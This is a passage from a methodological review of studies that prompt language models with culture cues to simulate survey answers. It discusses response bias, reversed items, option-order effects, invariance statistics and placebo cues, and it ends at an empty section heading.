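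Country accounted for 32% of the predictable variation in people's answers, but only 14% in Gemini's and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. It was the strongest predictor of people's support for reducing income differences, whereas in GPT-5-mini 67% of the predictable variation on that question came from how much the persona valued equal treatment. But the total predictable variation was larger in the models, and in absolute terms country had a somewhat bigger effect on Gemini than on people (0.087 against 0.060). The personas also had 21 stated values, so these results are weak evidence about prompts that give only a country. They do suggest that adding a detailed value profile can weaken the effect of the cue a researcher wants to study.

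A strong identity cue can have the opposite effect and dominate the answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) used American personas that included a political party. Across three models and three surveys, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models, was the most extreme. It answered all of a persona's items in one request, so carry-over from earlier answers may have contributed, but there was no sign that more capable models solve the problem.

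Bang and colleagues tried to make the answers more varied by raising the temperature, telling the model to avoid stereotypes and adding life stories. These changes lowered the correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. On Qwen3.8-27B, the personas' test–retest reliability was 33% to 59% of the human level. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, the improvement disappeared.

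Giving each persona stable disagreements with its own party on particular issues worked better. On one survey, these personas had a correlation error of 1.68 at nearly human reliability. The error was 2.24 to 2.54 for other personas at a similar reliability, and 1.10 between two samples of people. The equivalent for a study of culture cues would be to describe Egyptians who differ from the typical Egyptian in lasting ways. Human-looking correlations alone are weak evidence that a researcher has done this, since random noise can also produce them.

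### Why tidy answers can look like good measurement

Consistent answers are normally a good sign in a questionnaire, so several standard statistics give better scores when answers are over-determined. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that Cronbach's alpha was higher in models than in people for 79% of their combinations of model and subscale. The models' answers were more coherent and used less of the scale, with a typical spread about half that of people on two of the questionnaires. This coherence also blurred distinctions that people make. By a common criterion for telling two scales apart, 67% of the pairs of subscales were too similar in the models, compared with 33% in people.

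CFI can also become less sensitive to bias when items correlate more strongly. Suppose four items measure one value equally well, and a culture cue raises the intercept of one of them by 0.15 standard deviations. With two groups of equal size, requiring equal intercepts lowers CFI by about 0.014 if the items correlate at 0.3, so the questionnaire fails the usual test. If they correlate at 0.7, the same bias lowers CFI by only about 0.006, and the questionnaire passes.

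This happens because CFI compares a model's misfit with that of a baseline in which the items are unrelated. Stronger correlations make the baseline fit worse, so any misfit in the model looks smaller by comparison. RMSEA has no such baseline. In this example it worsens from 0.035 with the weaker correlations to 0.053 with the stronger ones, because less random scatter is left to hide the bias. The two indices disagree in a similar way for Cipriani and colleagues' simulated answers on digital confidence, where the CFI of 0.945 was close to the stricter conventional standard but the RMSEA of 0.091 was above the usual limit.

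Measures of factor similarity have a different weakness. The most common is Tucker's φ, which compares the loadings a₁, a₂, … in one group with the loadings b₁, b₂, … in another:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Two factors can have a high congruence coefficient (φ) even when their items rank in opposite orders. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in a model. The item that best reflects the value in people reflects it worst in the model, yet φ is 0.96, and researchers often treat 0.95 or more as a sign that two factors are equivalent. This happens because φ is high for almost any two sets of loadings that are all positive and fairly large.

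Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė dealt with this by shuffling the item labels in the model's loadings 500 times and recalculating φ each time. A model passed only if its real φ was higher than chance would explain.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
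| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest raw similarity, but the evidence is much stronger for work performance, where the match disappeared after shuffling. For that questionnaire, the other seven models gave no usable factor solution. A few of the failures on the last two questionnaires also come from models with no usable factor solution.

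The researchers also tested a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents with realistic answer frequencies and correlations without reading the questions. They fitted it to 163 employees' answers and used it to simulate 100 other employees. On their overall score for resemblance to human data, it reached 0.824 out of 1. The best language model scored 0.814, and the 100 employees' real answers scored 0.886. The copula had the advantage of being fitted to human answers to the same items, whereas the language models were given only a profile, so the similar scores don't mean that the models lack any relevant knowledge. But the copula has no concept of work or change, so a high score can't show that a model represents the latent variables behind the answers.

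A factor can replicate almost perfectly even when the answers fit the factor model badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) treated 25 models as respondents and asked each about its own habits, such as adding disclaimers. All five factors had a φ of at least 0.957 between two halves of the data, but a strict confirmatory model had a CFI of only 0.528. Both halves came from repeated runs of the same 25 models, so the high φ mostly shows that each model answers consistently. The low CFI means that many items also share something beyond their assigned factor.

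### What correlations leave open about a culture cue

Most of this evidence concerns correlations, which intercepts do not affect. A model's correlations could match those of humans exactly under every culture cue, and its intercepts could still be too biased to compare averages fairly.

Pooling answers from several cues makes the correlations between items harder to interpret. If two items are unrelated among a model's Egyptian personas and among its German ones, but the Egyptian cue raises both by two standard deviations, they correlate at 0.5 in the combined data. A factor analysis would then find a shared factor that reflects only the difference between the two cues, so the factor could not serve as independent evidence that the cue shifted a value. Researchers need to calculate the correlations within each cue first.

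A detailed persona can itself make the loadings equal across countries. If the description includes a line saying that the person strongly values following rules, the model will probably agree with obedience items whether the person's country is Egypt or Germany. Metric invariance would then hold because the model interprets that line the same way each time, and the "latent value" would be the line itself. This result would still be useful because it would rule out a change in how the model connects the line to the items. But it would not show that obedience means the same thing when the model portrays Egyptians and Germans without such a line.

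Suchecki and Florès's data would allow a fairly good test across countries. Three of their 15 questions concern social trust, asking whether most people can be trusted, try to be fair and try to be helpful. The data include 500 simulated respondents and 500 matching people for each of the 28 countries. With only three items, a one-factor model has no degrees of freedom and cannot fail the configural test, so only the metric and scalar tests would be informative.

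The averages already suggest that the three items don't work the same way in models and people. Compared with the matching people, Gemini's answers were 0.56 human standard deviations lower on trust, but 0.17 higher on fairness and 0.51 higher on helpfulness. A single shift in social trust could not move the items in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini's answers were higher on all three, by 0.49, 1.06 and 1.02. Such gaps would distort a comparison between Gemini's answers as Poles and those of real Poles, but would cancel out in a comparison between its answers as Poles and as Spaniards if each item's gap was the same for both countries.

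## Experiments with reversed items and reordered options

GPT-5-mini gave higher answers than people on all three social trust questions, where a high number means trust. It may have expressed more trust, or it may have favoured high numbers regardless of the question. Reversed items, which are worded in the opposite direction, can separate these explanations. For example, an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but a respondent who agrees with everything will agree with both.

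### Separating a trait from a response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reversed items to study 56 language models. They treated each model as one respondent, gave it no persona, and described its answers with this equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer to an item, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is their response bias and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary (forward) item and −1 for a reversed one. With enough items the noise averages out, and a respondent's average answers to the forward items (F) and the reversed items (R) are:

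F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

A stronger trait raises F and lowers R, while a stronger bias raises both. To see which matters more across respondents, take the covariance of the two averages. The terms that mix trait and bias cancel, which leaves:

Cov(F, R) = variance of b − variance of θ

Respondents differ more in the trait than in the bias if F and R correlate negatively, and more in the bias if they correlate positively. If the trait and bias are independent, F and R have the same variance, and the share of variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R.

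The same two averages give estimates for each respondent. Half their difference measures the trait, and half their sum measures the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward anxiety items and 3.4 on reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Reverse-scoring the 3.4 gives 2.6. The model's estimated trait is the average of 4.2 and 2.6, which is 3.4, and its bias is half the difference, which is 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward items would rate the model very anxious, while one who used only the reversed items would rate it fairly calm.

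### What Meyer and colleagues found

The main test was a 300-item personality questionnaire covering five traits, with 40% to 60% of the items for each trait reversed. Among 20,993 people, the correlation between average scores on the forward and reversed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the 56 models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Response bias therefore accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models.

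Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but the share is still 78% to 87% without them. The result also barely changed when Meyer and colleagues used only reversed items without a negation, so trouble with words like "not" doesn't explain it.

They then looked at 29 instruments, each a scale or task for a single trait. Five were the personality scales and 24 measured risk preference, some through choices between gambles. In a gambling task, the equivalent of a reversed item is a problem where the risky option is labelled A instead of B. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers looked very consistent, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and for one task alpha fell to −0.52. Across the instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reversed items and this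 apparent consistency was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. A high alpha on a value scale without reversed items is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers reflect a value.

Among the open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open-weight models. Their bias matched a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

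The 81% to 90% figure depends on how much the models differ in the trait as well as on how biased they are. If developers train their models to have similar personalities, even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining differences. This may partly explain why the proprietary models' forward and reversed averages still correlated positively even though their bias was sometimes no larger than a person's.

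The figure also describes differences between models, not between culture cues. If a model has a bias of 0.8 under both a Japanese and an Egyptian cue, subtracting one score from the other cancels it out. The bias distorts the comparison only if it differs between the cues. Meyer and colleagues used no culture cues or value questionnaires, so we can't tell from their result how often that happens.

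People in some countries agree with survey statements more readily than people in others, regardless of their content. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family and gender attitudes in Europe, cites evidence that this tendency, called acquiescence, is stronger in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. A model that imitated Spanish respondents well could reproduce this tendency along with their values.

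### Why a uniform bias passes the scalar test

Suppose a cue adds the same amount, c, to every answer and leaves the latent value η alone. If every item has the same loading λ, the expected answer to an item with intercept ν is:

ν + c + λη = ν + λ(η + c/λ)

The left side describes a bias of c on every item, and the right side describes a latent value that is higher by c/λ, with no bias. Both predict the same averages, variances and covariances, so the scalar test, which checks whether one latent shift can explain all the changes in average answers, passes perfectly.

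In an invented example with four items about obedience, two items have loadings of 0.8 and the two reversed items have loadings of −0.8. The table compares a value shift of 0.5 with a cue that adds 0.4 to every answer.

| Item | Change from the value shift | Change from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Children should obey their parents | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Workers should follow their manager's orders | +0.4 | +0.4 |
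| Children should question their parents' rules | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Workers should ignore orders they think are wrong | −0.4 | +0.4 |

A researcher who asked only the first two questions could not tell the explanations apart. Asking all four makes the bias obvious, because no latent shift can raise the forward and reversed items together. The scalar model therefore fits best with a shift of zero, which is wrong by 0.4 on every item.

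Reversed items also help when the value and the bias shift at the same time. Suppose the forward items rise by 0.6 and the reversed ones fall by 0.2. Half the difference between the two changes is 0.4, which is the value's effect on each item and corresponds to a latent shift of 0.5. Half their sum is 0.2, which is the bias's effect. This assumes that the forward and reversed items measure obedience equally well, but "Ignore orders they think are wrong" might bring whistleblowers to mind under one cue and mutineers under another.

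Unequal loadings make a uniform bias detectable in principle but may not help much in practice. With the loadings from the earlier example (1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7) and the same variances, adding 0.4 to every answer would produce a false latent shift of about 0.46. CFI would fall by only about 0.003, within the usual limit of 0.01.

Simulations of human surveys show the same problem. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) compared two groups with equal latent averages, one of which tended to agree with items. When every item was worded in the same direction, the questionnaire passed every level of invariance testing, but the estimated latent averages differed by 0.19 standard deviations when the tendency was moderate and by 0.35 when it was strong.

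On balanced questionnaires, a strong tendency to agree already caused a failure at the configural step because the simulated respondents varied in how much they agreed. This variation made the items correlate in a way that the intended factors could not explain. A cue that added the same amount to every simulated respondent's answers would not change the correlations and would cause a failure only at the scalar step. Adding a separate agreement factor, with the same loading on every item, fixed the problem on the balanced questionnaires. On the one-directional questionnaires, the software often couldn't find a solution because it could not separate agreement from the trait.

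An ordinary invariance test can miss acquiescence bias even when the questionnaire is balanced. *Controlling acquiescence bias in measurement invariance tests* (Aichholzer, 2015) compared three education groups in Germany and in the United States on short, fully balanced personality scales. Acquiescence explained 14.2% of the variance in answers among the least educated Americans, compared with 3.9% among the most educated. But the groups' average levels of acquiescence differed only slightly, and the tests led to nearly the same conclusions whether or not the model included an agreement factor. Estimating the bias directly from the forward and reversed items is therefore safer than relying on a failed invariance test to reveal it.

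### Centring the Portrait Values Questionnaire

The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reversed items. Each of the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey version describes a person who cares about something, such as being rich, following rules or having fun. A cue that made a model more likely to answer "like me" would therefore raise its scores on all ten values.

The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting each respondent's average answer from their scores. If a cue adds 0.4 to every answer, the average also rises by 0.4, and the centred scores don't change. Centring makes sense because the questionnaire covers conflicting values. Somebody who identifies strongly with both the thrill-seeker and the person who avoids all danger may just tend to give high ratings. Portraits of opposing values therefore help reveal this tendency, as reversed items do.

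Researchers dispute whether the average is only a response bias. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that people who rate everything as important may really be more guided by values in general. If a culture cue made a model express more commitment to every value, centring would remove that change too.

Centring also makes each score depend on all the others. Suppose a cue raises the six items on security, conformity and tradition by one point each and leaves the other 15 alone. The average across all 21 items rises by 6/21, or 0.29. The centred scores for those three values rise by 0.71, and the scores for the other seven fall by 0.29, even though the answers behind them did not change. A researcher could correctly report that tradition became more important relative to pleasure, but it would be wrong to report that the model now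 rates pleasure lower.

The centred answers are hard to factor-analyse because they always add up to zero. Any one answer can be worked out from the other 20, so the covariance matrix has no inverse, which standard maximum likelihood estimation needs. Centring also creates negative correlations. If three items are unrelated and vary equally, centring makes every pair correlate at −0.5. With 21 such items, the correlation is only −0.05, but centring can still distort the results by removing part of any real factor that the items share. Chan (2003), in *Analyzing Ipsative Data in Psychological Research*, warns that a factor analysis gives misleading results if it treats data with a constant sum as ordinary data.

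GESIS therefore recommends raw answers for factor analysis and centred scores for comparing groups. This is sensible, but it means that the invariance test applies to the raw answers, where a uniform bias can pass as a value shift, while the conclusion about cultures comes from untested centred scores. Researchers can test centred scores across groups, but Aichholzer notes that this takes extra computation and has rarely been done.

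### Do models tend to agree?

People tend to say yes, and one might expect models trained on human writing to do the same. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on legal texts in English, German and Polish. For example, a model might have to choose whether a contract clause was valid or void. In other versions, it had to answer yes or no to whether it agreed, or whether it disagreed, that the clause was valid.

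Braun concluded that in English the models were biased towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in the other two languages. But the evidence from the "disagree" version is weaker than it looks, because Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option, "void", in the neutral version. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" amounts to saying that the clause is valid, which is the first option, so the two counts would differ even for an unbiased model.

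Combining the "agree" and "disagree" versions gives a fairer check for a lean towards yes. A consistent model should answer yes to one version and no to the other, so half its answers should be yes, whatever its position on the clauses. In Braun's English data, GPT-4o answered yes 49% of the time, and the other four models did so 60% to 65% of the time. By this measure, those four leaned towards yes, although some of them may have misread "disagree".

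On legal questions, GPT-4o's share of yes answers was 50% in German and 66% in Polish. If the language caused this difference, switching the language of a prompt could change a model's response bias as well as its cultural associations. But the tasks also differed between languages, so they could be the cause. Legal questions also have right answers, unlike value items, so any bias may be much larger or smaller on a value survey.

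Meyer and colleagues' results also give little support to the idea that models have a general habit of agreeing. Some of the models they tested favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end. The researchers argue that sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, is therefore an unlikely explanation, because sycophancy should push models in the same direction. These differences also mean that no single correction will work for every model.

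### Option order and labels

A model can also favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a large survey by the US Census Bureau. They changed the order of the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and measured what they called A-bias:

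A-bias = average probability of choosing A − 1 / number of options

Their example question is whether a person has given birth in the past year. With "yes" as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With "no" as option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. Rescaling each pair to add up to 1 gives "yes" a probability of 88% in the first order and 16% in the second, for an average of 52%. The A-bias is 0.36.

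All the models had substantial A-bias, which was strongest in models with at most a few billion parameters. The bias persisted when the researchers moved the letter A to other positions, so both the letter itself and the order of the options affected the answers.

Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, gave nearly equal probability to every answer on every question once their responses were averaged over the different answer orders. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but even GPT-4, whose answers were the most similar to people's, was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Models therefore look most similar to populations whose own answers are evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with questions from the World Values Survey. So a model may look more like one country than another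 because people in the first country are more divided.

These models are now old, and the questions were about an unspecified person, so uncertain answers were partly reasonable. Meyer and colleagues later reversed the order of the answer scale for their open-weight models. The link between reversed items and apparent consistency remained strong, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95 across ten prompting conditions. This makes sense because a model that favours one end of the list will still treat every item alike when all the scales are reversed. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, which nobody had tested. That could separate a preference for a position from a value, but detecting a preference for the word "agree" would still require reversed items, because the word moves with the scale.

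Even a letter preference that stays the same under every cue can distort a comparison, because probabilities can't go above 1. Suppose a culture cue raises the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no") by 1. A model with no letter preference that starts at 50% would rise 23 percentage points, to 73%. Now suppose the model also has a preference for A worth 3 in log-odds. With "yes" as option A, its probability rises from 95% to 98%. With "yes" as option B, it rises from 5% to 12%. The average rise across the two orders is only 5 points, less than a quarter of the rise without a letter preference. If a model returns a probability for each option, as JEV does, a researcher can avoid this distortion by comparing log-odds, which rise by 1 in both orders.

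## Experiments that vary the culture cue and the wording around it

In 2024, Tao and colleagues asked five GPT models ten World Values Survey questions and used the answers to place the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One prompt told the model that it was an average human being, and another added that it was born and living in a particular country. According to the summary in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, when the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The models that came after GPT-3.5 Turbo responded better to a named country, but naming one sometimes moved the answers further from those of people in that country.

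To draw the map, researchers standardise each country's average answers to the ten questions. They then use principal component analysis to find the two weighted combinations of questions that capture the most variation between countries, and put the model's answers through the same calculation. A model can therefore move a long way on the map when only two or three of its answers change.

Tao and colleagues asked others to repeat the work with open models and to test prompt wording more systematically. Later studies have mostly varied either the wording or the culture cue. Few have varied both at once, which is necessary to find out whether a cue's effect holds when the wording changes.

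### Changing the wording without a culture cue

In 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad put the same ten questions to 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and six other small open models, including Mistral-7B and the Arabic-focused AceGPT-7B. None of their 30 prompts named a country. Each prompt combined one of three tones (neutral, friendly or combative) with one of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical individual".

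The ten models that could be placed on the map all fell on the self-expression side, including the Chinese ones. The other two could not be placed because Llama 3.1 8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT did not answer the question on national pride.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B's answers by 2.4 map units, the largest such shift. Averaged over the models, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed answers towards self-expression and secular-rational values. These opposite tones may have had similar effects because most of the friendly prompts and nearly all of the combative ones ask for candour, with words like "honest", "genuine" and "frank". People might also answer a question about abortion differently when asked to be frank, so some of this shift may be a reasonable response to the request.

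To compare such shifts with the differences researchers want to interpret, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten repeats of one prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means a single run of the questionnaire can't reliably distinguish the model from the average model.

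The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers, and above 2 for 14. The median was 0.87. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only two for GPT-4o-mini, although both models received the same prompts. Adding the two standard deviations overstates the combined noise, a deliberately cautious choice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio is probably too low because σ_seed was zero by construction.

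Even a small rewording can change what a question measures. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often refused the survey's own wording, "How important is God in your life?" The paraphrase was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. The ratio fell to 0.95 with the original wording. When researchers paraphrase survey questions to test a model's stability, their results may partly reflect the paraphrases they chose.

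### A noise ratio for culture cues

The "cultural signal" in this ratio is the spread between models that all answer as a generic person. It would be large if the models differed for any reason, including their size or how readily they choose extreme numbers. It doesn't measure how one model's answers change when it answers as an Egyptian and then as a German.

For that question, the signal should be the difference between the two cues within one model, and the noise should be how much that difference changes with the wording. If x(cue, v) is the model's average answer under a cue and wording v, then:

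d(v) = x(Egyptian, v) − x(German, v)

cue noise ratio = standard deviation of d(v) across wordings / |average of d(v)|

This can give a different verdict. In an invented example, two models answer an obedience item under three wordings. They give the same answers under the German cue but different ones under the Egyptian cue.

| Wording | German cue, both models | Egyptian cue, model A | Difference, model A | Egyptian cue, model B | Difference, model B |
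|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Friendly | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Combative | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

Model A is sensitive to tone, but the tone affects both cues equally and cancels out of the comparison, so its cue noise ratio is 0. Model B has the same average difference, 0.6, but its ratio is 0.83. A researcher who used only the combative wording with Model B would have found almost no difference.

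The original ratio could easily reverse this conclusion. Model A's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 across wordings under either cue. If the average answers of the models in the study had a standard deviation of 0.4, Model A's ratio would be 1.25, and Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving items with a ratio that high out of cultural interpretations. Model B's answers never change under the Egyptian cue, so its ratio under that cue would be 0.

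When the cue noise ratio is high, relying on one wording is risky, but averaging over many can still give a precise result. With 30 independent wordings and a ratio of 1, the average difference would be about 5.5 times its standard error. Wordings that are variations on three tones, as in Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts, would not be independent.

Asseri and Asseri's comparison of Saudi and American personas under eight versions of the request comes closest to supplying these data.

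### Stability, extrapolation and steering

*Randomness, Not Representation* reports tests of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. To test stability, the researchers used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer scale and, in a separate test, asked for either an option's number or its full text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

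This is good evidence against attributing a country's values to a model based on its default answers. It is weaker evidence about culture cues, because the prompts in this test contained none. As with model A, a format effect that is the same under every cue would cancel out when the cues are compared.

To test extrapolation, the researchers checked whether a few of Hofstede's dimensions are enough to show which cultures resemble one another. Five models each answered the Values Survey Module as people from 13 different countries, 65 in all. The researchers grouped the countries using all six dimensions, regrouped them using fewer, and measured how well the groupings agreed. With only one or two dimensions, agreement was close to chance. The same was true of Hofstede's published scores for people, so the result mostly reflects how weakly the dimensions are related. Each country's answers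 came from only one model, so some of the groups may also reflect differences between models rather than countries.

The researchers tested steering by telling the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier work, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. This ratio fell to 1.94 after software optimised the prompt using half of the questions.

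Steering may have worked even if the figure is above 1. If the human data are country averages, they will usually lie near the middle of the scale, while a model has to choose one option per question. A real Nigerian's answers would probably also be further from the Nigerian average than that average is from the French one. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 is more informative because it shows that much of the original distance came from the prompt.

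### Prompt language and named identity

*LLMs and Cultural Values* is the largest comparison of language with identity. It covers Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and a Qwen model. The researchers asked 24 questions from the Values Survey Module and 39 from the World Values Survey in 11 languages, and matched each language with one country or region. In one version, the models answered in the local language from the perspective of "a human". In the other two, they answered from the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person, in either Turkish or English.

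| Prompt | Spread between countries, World Values Survey | Correlation with people, World Values Survey | Correlation with people, Hofstede dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, named culture | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, named culture | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean, and for people it was 0.21. On Hofstede's questions, changing the language produced a larger spread than naming a culture in English (0.21 against 0.15), but the resulting differences matched those between people much less closely. Random sampling is unlikely to explain this, since on average 87% of a model's repeated answers to a prompt were the same.

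Surprisingly, the models' answers matched people's less closely when the prompt was in the local language as well as naming the culture. Most of the people surveyed had answered translated questions, and for the World Values Survey the study started from the official translations. If the models had interpreted those questions as people did, any quirks of translation should have affected both sets of answers and raised the correlation. The drop suggests that many of the changes caused by language were specific to the models or to how the study turned the questions into prompts.

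The design always pairs a local language with its own culture, so it can't show whether the effect of an identity depends on the language. For example, it included no Turkish prompt asking for a German perspective. Asseri and Asseri varied identity and language separately, so they could see the Saudi–American gap shrink in Arabic.

### Personal details, roles and forecasts

The newest general-purpose models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wedgwood and colleagues tested both, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, in seven languages and 13 countries. They measured how far a cue moved a model towards the people of the named country:

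alignment gain = distance(answer without a cue, people) − distance(answer with the cue, people)

A positive gain means that the cue brought the answer closer. The distances run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Assigned role | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
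| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The results on language agree with those from the older models. Switching language without naming a country moved GPT-5.4's answers about 70% as far as assigning it a role did, but brought them no closer to people's answers. The baseline was always the model's English answer without a cue, so the figures for countries such as Egypt and China combine the effects of language and identity.

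Asking for a forecast gave the largest gains in three of the four models. One explanation is that models have more information about a country than they use when playing a role. Another is that models choose middle options more often when forecasting. Such answers score well because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the whole distribution of people's answers. If people divide evenly among four ordered options, an answer at either end of the scale is 0.50 from the distribution on average, while a middle option is only 0.33 away. A model that switched from an end option to a middle one when asked to forecast would gain 0.17 on such a question without using any information about the country.

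The gains were largest for religion and smallest for trust in institutions, which a general move to the middle would not obviously produce. They were also larger for Jordan and Egypt than for Britain and Canada. Both patterns suggest the models used some knowledge of the countries. But the models were not asked how "someone" would answer, with no country named, so the size of the general effect is unknown.

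Wedgwood and colleagues also used only one wording for each kind of request, so the difference between the role and forecast results could partly come from that wording. Gemini's figures are weaker evidence because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

### Placebo cues

A placebo cue is a sentence similar in form to the culture cue but with no relevant cultural information, such as "You are a person whose house number is 48". Researchers use it to measure how much answers change when any such sentence is added. Like "You are from Japan", the house number sentence lengthens the prompt and assigns an identity. If answers change just as much after it, the change under the Japanese cue is poor evidence that the model is responding to Japan in particular.

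One placebo is not enough, because any single sentence may have an odd effect. A researcher can instead compare the spread of answers across, say, ten countries with the spread across ten house numbers. If arbitrary changes to the text add the same amount of variance in both cases, then:

variance due to country = variance across country cues − variance across placebo cues

With standard deviations of 0.5 across countries and 0.3 across house numbers, the variance due to country is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which is a standard deviation of 0.4. If both standard deviations were 0.5, the variance due to country would be zero.

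Questions can serve as placebos too. Nationality should affect answers about religion but not answers to arithmetic questions. A model that changes its arithmetic when told it is Japanese is probably reacting to the extra text. Mukherjee and colleagues tested four models in a 2024 study of cultural conditioning and placebo effects. *LLMs and Cultural Values* quotes their finding that only GPT-4 "varies as expected across datasets and cues". All four models are now old, so it would be useful to repeat the test on current ones.

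It is hard to write a sentence with no cultural content. House numbers are fairly safe, but "You drink tea every morning" would suggest some countries more than others. Invented country names are also risky because they can sound Slavic or Arabic.

A stricter control is to name the wrong country. If a model has learned something specific about Indians, its answers should resemble Indians' answers more closely under an Indian cue than under other cues. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports the correlations needed to check this, across 23 questions from the World Values Survey. The table compares the matching cue with the study's Egypt/Arab cue, both in English.

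| People surveyed in | Correlation under the matching cue | Correlation under the Egypt/Arab cue |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Iran | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Brazil | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| India | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The German cue passes easily, although the Dutch cue matched Germans equally well. The Indian cue does badly, because the models' "Indian" answers resembled those of Germans (0.67) far more than those of Indians. Their "Arab" answers matched Indians much better than their "Indian" answers did. The Egypt/Arab cue may push the models strongly toward the answers of a religious, traditional society, while the Indian cue may change their default answers only slightly. Researchers who tested only the Egypt/Arab cue might conclude that the models reproduce Egyptians' values well, when the models may have learned a broad contrast between traditional and secular countries.

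A placebo cue can rule out the effect of adding a sentence, and a cue naming the wrong country can rule out a general effect of sounding foreign. Neither rules out item bias. For example, if "organisation" suggests a ministry under a Saudi cue, that effect comes from the cue's cultural content, so a placebo such as a house number won't reproduce it.

### Stable rankings with moving scores

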